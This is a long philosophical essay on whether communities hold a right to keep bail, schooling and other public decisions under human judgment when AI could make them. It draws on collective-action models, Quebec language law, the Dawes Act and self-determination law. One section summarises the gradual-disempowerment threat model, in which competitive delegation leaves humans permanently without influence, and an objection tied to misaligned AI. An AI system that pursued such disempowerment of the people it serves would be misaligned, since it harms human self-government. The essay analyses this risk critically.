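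Suppose that a panel of residents and an AI system would release exactly the same defendants next year, at the same cost. Someone who still prefers the panel sees some good, apart from the results, in people weighing a neighbour's liberty and having to explain their decision to him afterwards. I suspect many people would prefer the panel for bail, but very few would for calculating a rent benefit from a table. The claim that judging is good in itself is therefore plausible for only some of the county's 40,000 yearly decisions.

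One explanation of this value is that judging supports self-respect. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that deferring to a supposedly superintelligent agent would undermine people's understanding of themselves as sources of valid claims. This harm is serious, but it may not show that shared judgment is valuable in itself. If judgment matters because it produces self-respect, it is valuable as a means, and a county could look for other ways to produce self-respect. A defender of shared judgment as a participatory good has to say that being treated as someone whose reasons count is part of judging together, rather than a later benefit of it.

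### When few people take part

A bail officer usually decides alone, and most residents never see the file, so it isn't obvious that the residents are doing anything together. They could share in the judgment by electing the board, arguing about bail policy and questioning officers about particular cases, but many do none of these things.

Those who do take part often lose. Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, points out that a right to be subject only to one's own will would rule out democracy as well as slavery. A resident who votes for a stricter bail policy and loses must live under a policy she opposed. So the good must be something she can share even when she loses, rather than each resident ruling herself. It could include having her reasons heard and being able to hold the winners to the reasons they gave. A footballer whose team loses has still played the game, though the outvoted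 resident must also live with the result.

Low participation is a harder problem. Suppose that 1,500 of the 200,000 residents take part in a typical year, as officials, board members, jurors or speakers at hearings. If only they enjoy the participatory good, and it is worth 0.5 units to each, their interests total 750 units, which is less than the 1,000-unit burden assumed earlier for keeping a practised bail team. The right would fail even though the county is large, because most residents would get only the public good of having a bail team available.

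Taking part may be worth much more than 0.5 units to the people who do it, which would raise the total. At five units each, their interests come to 7,500. The good may also extend to people who take part less actively, which would add their interests to the total. Marmor observes that some common goods allow a division of labour, as literature does between writers and readers. A resident who follows a disputed bail case in the local paper and votes with it in mind resembles a reader of literature. But someone who never pays attention is not participating in any sense, and counting her would again treat the good as something like clean air.

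Rotation, as in jury service, also helps. If a different 1,500 residents took part every year, 60,000 would have done so after 40 years. A small body chosen at random doesn't give the residents outside it the good of taking part. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes scholars who argue that such a body, if it is large and diverse enough, can represent the public and reach better solutions, which may be a good reason to trust its decisions.

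### What AI decisions would end

Some uses of AI could increase shared judgment. A system could summarise 900 comments on school places so parents can see where they disagree before a meeting. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* argues that AI can help a public discover what it thinks, and so strengthen its collective agency and responsibility, as long as people don't treat the output as a prescriptive truth. The paper describes making such outputs binding as "profoundly disempowering."

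Shared judgment can survive even when an AI system's decisions are binding. Suppose a county's residents spend three months debating how much risk of a missed court date should justify jail. They vote on a standard, the AI system applies it to every defendant, and they debate it again each year. This county could easily have more shared judgment than one where a few officers apply an unwritten standard that nobody else knows. A defender of the group right can reply that a general standard never settles every case, so the system still makes choices that nobody debated, and that no official answers for a particular defendant's detention. These losses are real, but they reduce the good of shared judgment rather than end it.

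Anyone who claims that AI decisions end the good must also show how AI differs from human experts. A chapter by Bertsou and colleagues, summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares the two. Both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make decisions harder to understand, question and hold accountable. If the county's planning office already ignored residents and explained nothing, replacing its staff with software would not end shared judgment, because there was none. The objection to the software would apply equally to that office.

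AI decisions are most damaging when they replace both individual judgments and debate about the standards behind them. This happened in the invented county, where the board never discussed the four changes together and residents saw no reason to argue about weightings that nobody in the county had set. That debate could have happened even with the software in use. A defender who blames the transfer of decisions itself has to show that people usually stop debating standards once they stop applying them, which is plausible but needs evidence.

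The good could also survive if humans kept judgment over only some domains. Réaume says that a language community needs not only freedom from attack but also "a substantial array of contexts" in which people can use the language with dignity. French could disappear from one government counter and still thrive, but it would be in trouble if people could speak it only at home. Similarly, a county where people still made decisions about bail and schools while AI handled benefits and planning could have a rich practice of shared judgment, but not if people decided only what to name the parks.

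The proposed group right forbids the wholesale transfer of any domain without the group's agreement. But the participatory good requires only that enough important domains remain under human judgment, and it doesn't matter much which ones. A defender who wants to protect bail decisions in particular therefore needs a further reason that applies to bail.

### How weighty the interest is

Many participatory goods are valuable without giving anyone a right. A village choir may be the best part of its members' week, but the council doesn't wrong them by taking their rehearsal room for a clinic it needs. For shared judgment to give a group a right, it has to matter more than the choir does.

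Making a county's decisions together might give residents something a choir or club can't, because those decisions bind everyone in the county. Residents can make music with whomever they like, but they can't choose whose bail policy applies to them. Deciding together lets them exercise power over one another as equals and answer for it. Their interest in doing so would then be greatest where the county has the most power over people's lives, as it does when it jails someone before trial.

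Those are also the decisions in which mistakes do the most harm. The 40 people whom human officers would needlessly jail each year have a much stronger interest in accurate decisions than their neighbours have in making them together. The argument from participatory goods is weakest in cases like this, where people agree on what a better result would be and the software achieves it more often. It is strongest where people disagree about what a better result would be, as they do with school places. There is no agreed answer to whether a sibling at the school should count for more than a long bus ride, so a family that loses under a human decision can't easily say that software would have got it right.

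### A people's moral record

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, gives a different account of what a people loses. Epistocracy is rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions, and AI epistocracy is rule by an AI system that is more likely to make them than any humans, individually or together. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to the AI version. Critics who say that rule by experts fails to serve the public good, for example, have a much weaker case against a system that is by definition more likely than any humans to decide correctly.

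He defends the objection that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. The argument needs three premises: that a people can have such a record, that the opportunity to develop one is so important that its absence is a fundamental flaw, and that epistocracy does not provide this opportunity.

People often speak as if nations had moral records, for instance when they credit a country with abolishing the death penalty. A sceptic could credit the campaigners and legislators instead, but no campaigner can abolish the death penalty alone, and the law remains the country's achievement after she dies. A defender of the collective conception could explain this by saying that the citizens achieved it together, though it is less clear why later citizens, who did nothing, should share the credit. A defender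 of the corporate conception can answer this more easily, because on that view the people remains the same group.

The importance of the opportunity is more controversial. A chance to achieve something morally is also a chance to fail, and other people usually suffer when someone fails. A surgeon who declined to use a safer robot because she wanted a record of successful surgeries of her own would be treating her patients as material for her career. The 40 defendants could make the same complaint about the county. Donahue's defender can answer that a people, unlike the surgeon, is partly deciding about its own life, and that nobody would praise parents who made every hard decision for their adult children. This answer is more convincing for a choice about parks or taxes than for one that jails a small minority.

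Critics can also deny that AI rule removes the opportunity. Citizens governed by AI could still take in refugees, care for the sick or set up charities, and a people that chose AI rule to end an injustice might count that choice as its greatest achievement. Whether this is enough depends on what makes an opportunity adequate and an achievement meaningful. Later generations would have less to do, since AI would already be making the most important public choices. But if private achievements are enough, it is hard to explain why a people needs democracy to have a moral record.

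Low participation is less of a problem for the achievement argument than for the argument from participatory goods, because a people may be able to share in a record of achievement even when few of its members took part. The record also lasts after the activity ends. But a moral achievement requires getting something right, so a county that deliberated earnestly for years and always chose badly would have enjoyed a participatory good without any moral achievement. Donahue also presents his argument as a reason to value democracy, and using it to establish a right would require showing that the lost opportunity matters enough to impose duties on others.

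### Outsiders, residents and officials

If a group had a right to a participatory good against its own members, it could force them to help produce that good. A linguistic minority could make reluctant members speak its language, and a religious community could stop dissenters from leaving. Réaume rejects such duties as too burdensome, and some of these goods would lose their value without willing participants. She therefore holds that the right is against outsiders, who owe non-interference and perhaps resources but don't have to take part.

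A state law that made every county use the same AI bail system would clearly be interference by outsiders. The invented county is a harder case because its own board and offices made the changes. Even so, the residents can hold a right against those organisations without holding one against the neighbours who work in them.

Réaume uses a similar distinction to solve a problem in Canadian law. In a 1986 case from Montreal, Justice Beetz reasoned that a person's right to use English or French in court could not include a right to be understood, because the official being addressed had the same freedom to choose a language. Réaume answers that the duty should fall on the state, not on individuals. The court can then assign someone who speaks the language that person chose, without limiting any official's freedom to choose.

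In the county, then, no resident has to attend a hearing or become a bail officer. The board has to keep the posts open, hire people who want them and make sure the officers' decisions have effect. Officers have a duty to judge, but they accepted it when they took the job. An officer who works through a dull file only because it is her job is still judging, just as the tired trumpeter was still improvising.

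The resulting right is to the conditions for shared judgment, so the board has done its duty if it keeps the hearings open, even if nobody comes. All residents have to pay for this, including those who would rather have the software. Marmor's view permits the charge because he accepts that a group may have rights against its own members over how to use its resources. A resident who pays for a bail team she doesn't want gets a smaller tax refund, but she can still decide for herself what to value.

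## Delegation that is rational for each and costly for all

In the invented county, each of the four offices had a sensible reason to hand its decisions to AI, and none could have ended shared judgment by itself. Economists call it a collective-action problem when choices that benefit each member of a group leave them all worse off. If delegation works this way, residents may need a rule that binds every office, even when all the officials are conscientious. It is harder to show that residents have a right to such a rule.

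### One hundred offices

Suppose a region has 100 public offices, and an office that delegates its decisions to AI gains 5 units from lower costs and shorter queues. Each time an office delegates, every office, including that one, also loses 0.1 units, because there are fewer experienced officers for the offices to recruit from one another and fewer residents who are used to questioning decisions. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) similarly treats a society's capacity to check AI's output as a public good, which shrinks when people let AI do thinking they would otherwise have practised.

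An office is 4.9 units better off if it delegates, whatever the others do. But if all 100 delegate, each gains 5 and loses 10, a net loss of 5.

| Offices that delegate | Result for each of them | Result for each other office | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +4.9 | −0.1 | −5 |
| 50 | 0 | −5 | −250 |
| 99 | −4.9 | −9.9 | −495 |
| 100 | −5 | – | −500 |

Foresight doesn't help, because the last office to hold out is at minus 9.9 and can improve to minus 5 by delegating too. A voluntary agreement doesn't help much either. Each member gives up 5 units and saves 0.1 for every office in the agreement, so members gain only if there are more than 50 of them. With 60 members, each ends at minus 4 instead of minus 5, but every member would rather be outside, where the other 40 offices end at plus 1.

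Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find the same structure among firms that replace workers with AI. Workers who lose their jobs buy less, which reduces sales for every firm in the sector. A firm keeps all the wages it saves, but in a sector of ten equal firms it bears only a tenth of the lost sales it causes. Each firm therefore automates more than it would if the firms decided together, even when all of them foresee the result. A monopolist does not over-automate in this way, because it bears the whole loss.

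The monopolist's case complicates the example of the invented county, whose four offices answer to one board. The board could have added up the losses and stopped the changes, but it never debated the changes together, so its problem was inattention more than incentives. The 100-office model fits better where nobody is in charge of all the offices, as with neighbouring counties or separate states.

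### When the sixtieth office delegates

Shared judgment may hold up well until too few people practise it, rather than decline steadily. Suppose each office still gains 5 units by delegating, but nobody loses anything until the 60th office delegates. Too few experienced officers then remain to train new ones, residents stop following decisions, and all 100 offices lose 10 units each.

The first 59 delegations leave 59 offices 5 units better off and the other 41 unchanged, for a total gain of 295. A ban on all delegation would give up this gain without protecting anything more. The 60th delegation, however, gains one office 5 units and makes the 100 offices lose 1,000 in total. The right should therefore protect a minimum level of human judgment, in this case 41 offices, and need not forbid every delegation. Counting offices is a simplification, since a region that kept human judgment in 41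 parking offices but lost it in every court would have preserved little of what matters.

The 60th office would also lose by delegating, so it would hold back if it knew its position. But nobody knows where the threshold is, and an office expects to gain by delegating as long as it thinks it has less than a one-half chance of being the decisive one. This is a reason to set the limit early. Stopping at 50 offices instead of 59 gives up 45 units, which is worth doing if the chance that shared judgment would collapse between those points is above 4.5%.

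Reversing delegation is harder than stopping it. If all 100 offices have delegated, an office that takes back its decisions gives up 5 units and restores nothing, because 41 have to return together. Even if every office can cancel its contract with a month's notice, the region may have no practical way to recover its judgment.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present a model of learning in which moderately accurate AI advice can leave people better off, but advice above a threshold of accuracy can leave them worse off in the long run. Someone who works through a problem learns about her own case and adds a little to her community's general knowledge. AI advice on her case saves her the effort, but the community loses her contribution. General knowledge needs constant renewal, so it can dwindle to nothing if people make too little effort.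 Advice on particular cases then becomes useless too, because people need general knowledge to apply it.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Professional norms or institutional obligations can keep them learning, and the MIT Stone Center gives the example of professions with mandatory training. A benefits office might require its caseworkers to decide one file in ten without the software.

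The policy the researchers derive suits the county less well. They propose a temporary moratorium to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the accuracy of AI advice. In a bail court, deliberately making the advice less accurate would mean jailing some people by mistake so that their neighbours kept learning. Requiring officers to decide some cases themselves may also cause errors, but it doesn't make the software less accurate for everyone else.

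### Competition without a collective choice

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks has to take some account of them. If AI does the work, the government needs its citizens less, and their votes may have less influence in practice. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people.

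Competition pushes firms and states to delegate decisions to AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide, and a state that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals. The process can begin before AI is ready, because firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect it to replace. Each step benefits whoever takes it, and nobody has to choose the final result. People also can't count on one system to correct another. A state could restrain companies, but companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence the state. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in human extinction.

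In the 100-office model, an office that abstains survives while the shared good declines. The firms and states in *Gradual Disempowerment* may not survive if they abstain, so they are under much more pressure to delegate. A county's bail court is safer, since no rival court can take its cases by being faster.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that the convincing versions of this story depend on another danger, either misaligned AI, which pursues aims other than those of the people it serves, or a few humans ending up with most of the power. It argues that without misalignment, people would still own capital and could tax AI systems' earnings. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies could also see the danger coming and agree to avoid it. The notes also question whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since well-aligned AI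 might make them much better than people do.

The objection about concentrated power matters less for a group right than for a prediction about humanity. If the county's decisions passed to three company executives, humans would still be in control, but the county's residents would have lost it. The possibility that the handover is good is more damaging to the case for the right, because the right has to hold even then.

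Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse, when people also notice a trend, organise, resist and sometimes reverse it. Jedlička borrows the historian Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. A group right to keep human judgment would be one form of resistance. If Jedlička is correct, human judgment is less certain to be lost than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and a right to keep it is more realistic.

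*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control partly as an accumulation of local and often rational delegations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence and temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen when institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people lack the expertise to contest decisions. The invented county is partway through this process by its sixth year, but it could still hire and train new officers.

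### The nine-hour day

In the nineteenth century, the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill argued that a group may need a law to bind its own members. He imagined factory workers who would all benefit from working nine hours a day instead of ten for about the same wages. A worker who refused the tenth hour while the others worked it would lose his job or a tenth of his pay.

A general agreement among the workers would be unstable. If nearly all of them kept to nine hours, anyone who worked ten would get the full benefit of the agreement plus an extra hour's pay. So many might do this that the others would have to follow, and they would all work long hours for no more than their old wages. Mill concluded that workers might need a law to act on their own view of their interests. He used the case only as an illustration and did not recommend the law.

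The same reasoning applies when defendants erode the jury trial by accepting plea bargains one at a time, or when a union negotiates an agreement on AI so that its members don't undercut one another.

But Mill's workers agree about what they want, and the rule's drawbacks fall mostly on them. Keeping human judgment also harms people who may want something else, such as the 40 defendants whom the county's officers would needlessly jail. A nine-hour rule is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check when a factory closes but will struggle to tell whether a bail officer weighed a case or just signed the draft.

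### French in Quebec

Quebec's language law limits individual choice to preserve a shared language. The Charter of the French Language (Bill 101), adopted in 1977, made French the province's only official language. It let English public schools continue but barred most children whose parents had not been educated in English in Quebec, so it restricted French-speaking families as well as newcomers.

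A French-speaking parent might want her child educated in English because English is useful across North America. Her choice alone has almost no effect on French, but if most parents choose English, French may be used less in public life. Patten (2018) examines the argument that speakers in this position may prefer to accept some limits on their choices in order to preserve their language.

*Why should liberals care about collective agents as such?* (Boileau 2024) cites Jacob Levy's observation that some speakers would rather switch languages than take on the burden of keeping their own. It also discusses Daniel Weinstock's case of a language that declines only because another group is larger and its speakers have an incentive to join that group. Nobody has acted unjustly, so liberal theory offers no obvious argument for intervening. The county's residents would face the same difficulty if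 every office delegated for good reasons.

Bill 101 also affected people who had never shared its aim. Bourhis (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Bill 101 on the English-speaking Communities of Quebec*, reports that the English-speaking minority laments its decline in education, health care and government services. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the law's French-only sign requirement violated freedom of expression. Richards, in a C.D. Howe Institute paper (2024), considers this an extraordinarily broad reading of the constitution. The school rule, now somewhat wider, guarantees access to children whose parents received their early schooling in English anywhere in Canada (Policy Options, 2025).

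The comparison between protecting a language and protecting human judgment fails in an important way. A child can learn arithmetic as well in French as in English, so protecting French need not make the teaching worse. But if AI makes better bail decisions than people do, leaving them to people makes them worse. French speakers also use their language every day, whereas most residents never see a bail file.

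### Land after 1887

When Native American peoples held their reservations communally, no individual member could sell part of the land. The General Allotment Act of 1887, also called the Dawes Act, divided reservations into individual plots, usually of 160, 80 or 40 acres. The government declared the remaining land surplus and offered it for sale. The law was meant to dissolve tribal lands and leadership and to assimilate Indian families, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1887*. Native holdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million by 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*.

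This looks like the 100-office model applied to land. A family that needs money sells its plot, its neighbours do the same, and the people eventually loses most of its territory. *Wrongs of Property Rights* (2021) uses an economic model with two goods, food and a cultural good, to show that a community can be better off with communal property, even though shared ownership tempts members to leave the work to others. The paper suggests that this helps explain why allotment reduced the welfare of Indigenous people.

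But individual sales explain only part of the 90-million-acre loss. No family chose to sell the "surplus" land, which made up about two thirds of it. About 60 million acres passed out of Native ownership this way, according to the Native Land Information System's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*.

Many of the other transfers were not free choices either. Greenwald describes commissions that identified "competent" owners and forced them to take outright title, which left their land open to sale. Swindlers took land from others. Allotment is therefore mainly an example of an outside government removing a group's protection against the break-up of its land. For the county, it suggests that a right to keep human judgment would have to bind the state government as well as the local offices.

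Congress ended allotment in 1934 and kept the remaining plots in trust indefinitely, but the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* notes that owners could still ask the government to lift the restrictions on sale. Lavoie (2018) finds similar limits on Indigenous property in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Governments often impose them for fear that owners will sell too cheaply or against their own long-term interests. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2021) points out that these limits also restrict the people they protect.

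A ban on sales can preserve land, but officers can lose their skill even if the county never gives up its authority. Lost judgment may be easier to recover than lost land, though, because the county can train new officers, while a people usually has to get its land back from other owners.

### From a shared loss to a right

A collective-action problem gives people a reason to coordinate, but ordinary regulation, which doesn't require anyone to have a right to human judgment, may be enough. In the 100-office model, each delegation makes the other 99 offices worse off by a total of 9.9 units. A charge of that amount would deter an office that gains 5 and still allow one that gains 12 to delegate, which is the best result for the group. In the threshold version of the model, a regulator could sell 59 permits to the offices that gain most from AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a similar conclusion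 about firms. Of the six policies they examine, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem.

The shared good may also be worth less than the gains from delegating. If each delegation took 0.04 units from every office instead of 0.1, universal delegation would leave each office 1 unit better off, and a rule against it would hurt them all. The break-even point is 0.05 units. Nobody can look up the actual loss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people tend to understate what a public good is worth to them in the hope that others will pay for it.

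The 5 units may also include benefits that individuals have their own rights to, such as fewer needless days in jail. The collective-action argument needs another argument, such as the one from participatory goods, to establish how much weight the residents' interest has.

A group that abstains may also lose to its rivals. If only 40 of the 100 offices agree not to delegate, each gives up 5 units and saves 4. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this problem among states. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence, the countries with the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps" and think success will depend on international coordination.

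This objection has less force when the good is local. A county that keeps its bail team gets the benefit of that team even if every other county delegates, and defendants cannot take their cases elsewhere. Its planning office has more to lose by keeping human judgment, because a builder who wants a quick decision can choose a site across the county line. An army facing a faster enemy has even more to lose. The case for a right is therefore stronger for a county's courts than for decisions on which it competes with others.

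### What an immunity adds

Regulation works only as long as the government wants to keep it. A legislature that limits delegation by statute can repeal the limit when money is short, and it has much the same incentives as the offices. The savings from AI appear in this year's budget, while the loss of skill may not be obvious for a decade.

If the state constitution gives residents an immunity against the permanent transfer of bail decisions, a contract that attempts one has no legal effect. Residents can challenge it without proving that the software made bad decisions, and a later board doesn't have to pay to get out of it. The immunity also protects the board from pressure, since a vendor gains nothing by offering a discount for a transfer the board cannot make.

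An immunity does not stop gradual loss, however. Sixty offices can each sign a contract they are free to cancel, and together cross the threshold without anyone permanently giving up authority. To prevent this, the residents also need a claim that requires the board and the state to keep enough trained officers deciding real cases.

The rigidity that makes an immunity useful also makes mistakes harder to correct. If shared judgment turned out to be worth less than its protectors had assumed, a legislature could amend a statute within months, but changing a constitution might take years. A constitution could therefore forbid irreversible transfers and require the state to maintain a minimum level of human judgment, leaving ordinary law to set that level.

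## A people's right of self-determination

International law already gives peoples a right to self-determination, which is a right over their common decisions. A people whose decisions all come from AI hardly seems to be determining anything, but the right doesn't settle every case. States wrote it mainly with foreign rulers in mind, and it fits some transfers of decisions to AI much better than others.

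### What the legal texts provide

Under Article 1 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), all peoples "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development." They may also use their natural wealth as they choose. States must respect and promote the right of self-determination. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the General Assembly adopted at the same time, opens with the same article.

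According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 12* (1984), states put the article on self-determination first because the effective guarantee of individual rights depends on it. The Committee, which monitors the civil and political covenant, calls the right inalienable, which matters if a people ever wants to vote it away. It also asked states to describe the processes that let people exercise the right, and complained that some governments had merely cited their election laws. The complaint was about reporting, but it suggests that holding elections doesn't by itself prove that a people governs itself.

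The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) applies the right of self-determination to peoples who live inside states that others control. Article 3 repeats the covenants' wording for these peoples. Article 4 adds a right to autonomy or self-government in their internal and local affairs, and to the means of funding it. Article 18 gives them the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures, and to keep and develop their own decision-making institutions. The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, so it does not bind states as a treaty does.

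Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through the peoples' own institutions, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent to laws and administrative measures that may affect them. Suppose a welfare ministry plans to replace its caseworkers on Indigenous land with software. Consent is free if the ministry doesn't threaten to cut benefits, and prior if the ministry asks before it signs the contract. For consent to be informed, the people would need to know what the software decides and whether anybody could overrule it. A UN Human Rights Council document confirms that the requirement extends beyond mines and dams to legislation and other activities of states and industry.

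It is less clear whether Article 19 gives Indigenous peoples a veto. The Declaration forbids relocating an Indigenous people without its consent, and uses similarly strict language about storing hazardous waste on Indigenous land. Article 19 requires states only to consult "in order to obtain" consent. A ministry that consulted honestly and got a refusal could argue that it had met its duty, though the people could answer that consultation is pointless if a refusal changes nothing.

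The right has an internal and an external aspect. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes the internal aspect as what a people exercises within an existing state, and the external aspect as its right to define its place among other nations. CERD, the UN committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination, links the internal aspect to every citizen's right to take part in public affairs. The committee's main example of the external aspect is liberation from colonial rule. It also holds that peoples have no general right to secede unilaterally, so a region that objected to its national government's use of AI could not leave on that ground alone.

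### Belonging to a group that does well

Whether good government by AI would violate self-determination depends partly on why self-determination is valuable, which the legal texts do not explain. In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) start from membership in what they call encompassing groups, which are large groups whose members acquire a common culture by growing up in them. Members recognise one another, and other people notice their membership. They are members by belonging rather than by achievement. Being Welsh, for example, does not require passing exams, as becoming a surgeon does.

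Such a group's culture shapes many of the choices its members have, and they may feel an insult to the group as an insult to themselves. The group's prosperity and dignity therefore affect their well-being. Margalit and Raz value self-government largely as a way to protect that prosperity and dignity, and they think a group's members are usually best placed to judge whether they need it.

In a hypothetical nation of 300,000 people with its own language, AI makes nearly all public decisions and makes them well. Schools teach the language, courts respect local custom and the young stop emigrating. On this account, the nation has given up a means of protecting its culture but still has the culture. Its members might feel humiliated if their neighbours thought of them as wards of a machine. That would be a real loss, but the humiliation would presumably fade if the neighbours adopted AI government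 too.

Margalit and Raz's account still doesn't allow an outsider to install an AI government. They defend a nation's right to decide whether to govern itself, and the nation hasn't exercised that right if nobody asked its people. So on their view, the objection to AI government is strong when others impose it but weak when the people choose it. The argument that members know best what their group needs is also weaker if the AI knows better.

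### Makers and takers

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz (2015) thinks colonised peoples would still have had a complaint if one of the later colonial governments that tried to reform had succeeded in protecting everybody's basic rights. Stilz's reason is that citizens are both "takers" who benefit from their institutions and "makers" with an interest in creating them together. On this view, violations of rights don't fully explain why colonised peoples had a claim to independence.

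Giving everyone a vote does not fully meet that interest either. Stilz imagines that France overthrew Libya's dictator in 2011, annexed the country, governed it justly and gave Libyans the same votes as other French citizens. A joint referendum of France and Libya could even have approved the annexation, because the French far outnumber Libyans. Libyans would have had an equal say as individuals but no separate say as a people. The histories of Ireland and Algeria support the same conclusion, since both sought independence from states in which their people had gained the vote.

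In her own view, a state may rule a people only if it protects basic rights, including the freedom to form and express political opinions, and most citizens actually affirm their cooperation in sustaining it. A state that gained its rule by conquest can later meet these conditions. Americans overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893, but 93% of voters later supported statehood.

This view explains how a person can object to a decision she agrees with. Stilz says she would feel disrespected if a dean overruled her department's choice of a new colleague, even if the dean appointed the candidate she had wanted. The same complaint would apply if the dean installed software to make the choice, but not if the department itself had decided to let the software choose.

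On Stilz's view, good government by AI would therefore violate the right if the people did not affirm it or were not free to criticise it. But she does not require full democracy, so a free people could apparently affirm a government in which AI made most decisions. Citizens would still pay taxes and obey the law, which she counts as contributions to a shared project. They would not have to be active in politics, just as she values her university although she can't name all its deans.

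This helps with the difficulty that only a small minority of the county's residents take part in its decisions, because the others may still value belonging to a county that governs itself. It also makes the right easier to satisfy without human judgment. If people can be makers just by paying taxes and approving of the result, those in an AI-run nation can be makers without ever weighing a public decision.

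### The perfect legislature

Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, ask for more than approval. They imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes a description of current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. A country as unjust as most existing ones would have weighty reasons to adopt the algorithm, but Lovett and Zuehl think it would also lose something by doing so. Everyone would be equally powerless, so the loss can't be that some people would have more power than others.

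They argue that citizens would no longer jointly author their political life. People jointly author an outcome when it results, in the normal way, from an intention they share. If two people paint a house blue together, each intends that they paint it together, their plans fit together, and each is ready to do her part if the other does hers. Neither controls the whole result, but it expresses their shared intention. Voters in a democracy can similarly author a pension system by electing the party that promises to create it.

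On this account, an AI government would express its citizens' intentions only if their shared aims caused its policies. It would not be enough for citizens to like the government, or for its laws to match their wishes closely. Lovett and Zuehl discuss a community whose elders make the decisions but would lose their position if people stopped supporting them. The members have authored their rule by elders, but not the elders' decisions. A nation would be in the same position if it could dismiss its AI at the next election but had no influence on the AI's policies before then.

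The algorithm example is persuasive that something would be lost, but not about how much. Lovett and Zuehl accept that self-government may be worth having only if people do it well enough. They also think citizens who take no part miss out on its good, so many people in existing democracies might lose less than the theory suggests.

### Estlund's doubt and a reply

People in a democracy are subject to the will of others, as the county's outvoted resident is. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, describes this subjection as symmetrical, in that nobody has legal power over another person without that person having the same power over them. Treating the people as a single agent doesn't end this subjection, because even if that agent governed itself, each citizen would be an individual ruled by a different agent, the collective.

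If that is right, a defender can't say that AI would take away citizens' freedom from being ruled, because citizens never had that freedom. The symmetry might even survive, since no citizen would have legal power over another if the algorithm applied equally to everyone and nobody controlled it. In practice, however, somebody has to maintain an AI system and set its aims, and that person could acquire the kind of power that symmetry rules out.

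Estlund adds a difficulty about competence. Adults are generally allowed to make their own mistakes, but parents may stop a small child from making serious ones. If a large enough gap in competence can justify interfering with someone's own life, it might also justify unequal political power, especially since a voter's mistakes affect other people. He does not conclude that it does, but thinks defenders of democracy must answer the challenge. A very capable AI widens this gap in competence.

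Joint authorship offers a reply to the doubt about self-rule. A clarinettist in a jazz quartet doesn't control the performance, and the other players constrain what she can do, but she is still one of its authors. Lovett and Zuehl think citizens can author laws in the same way, even in a very large country, because authorship depends on the influence of everyone who shares the intention, not on each person's influence alone.

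Outvoted citizens are harder to count as authors of policy. Lovett and Zuehl admit that they do not author the policy they opposed, and that permanent minorities have relatively little self-government. But someone who loses a vote on whether Britain's health service should get £190 billion or £200 billion may still share the intention to have a health service, and so be an author of its existence.

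On this reply, much of what Estlund says remains true. Citizens are still ruled by others, but they gain a share in the ruling. That share explains why a people has something to lose when AI takes over, but it doesn't show that the loss outweighs the benefit of better decisions.

### Who imposed it, who sold it and who instructs it

Suppose a powerful neighbour occupies the nation of 300,000 and installs an AI system that sets taxes, assigns housing and decides criminal cases. The right of self-determination clearly applies. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states must not interfere in other states' internal affairs in ways that harm the exercise of the right, and CERD mentions a prohibition on "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation." Good results would not justify the imposed system, for the same reason that they do not justify colonialism. If the neighbour instead made the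 system a condition of a loan, the case would depend on whether the nation could realistically refuse.

Stilz's one exception is that foreign rule may be legitimate for a time if a people can't yet maintain institutions that protect basic rights, as could happen after a civil war. An impartial international body should decide whether a case qualifies and ideally run the transition, aiming to hand over power as soon as possible. An AI administration could be justified in the same way only if it prepared people to replace it, so one that worked well for 20 years but trained no judges would not qualify.

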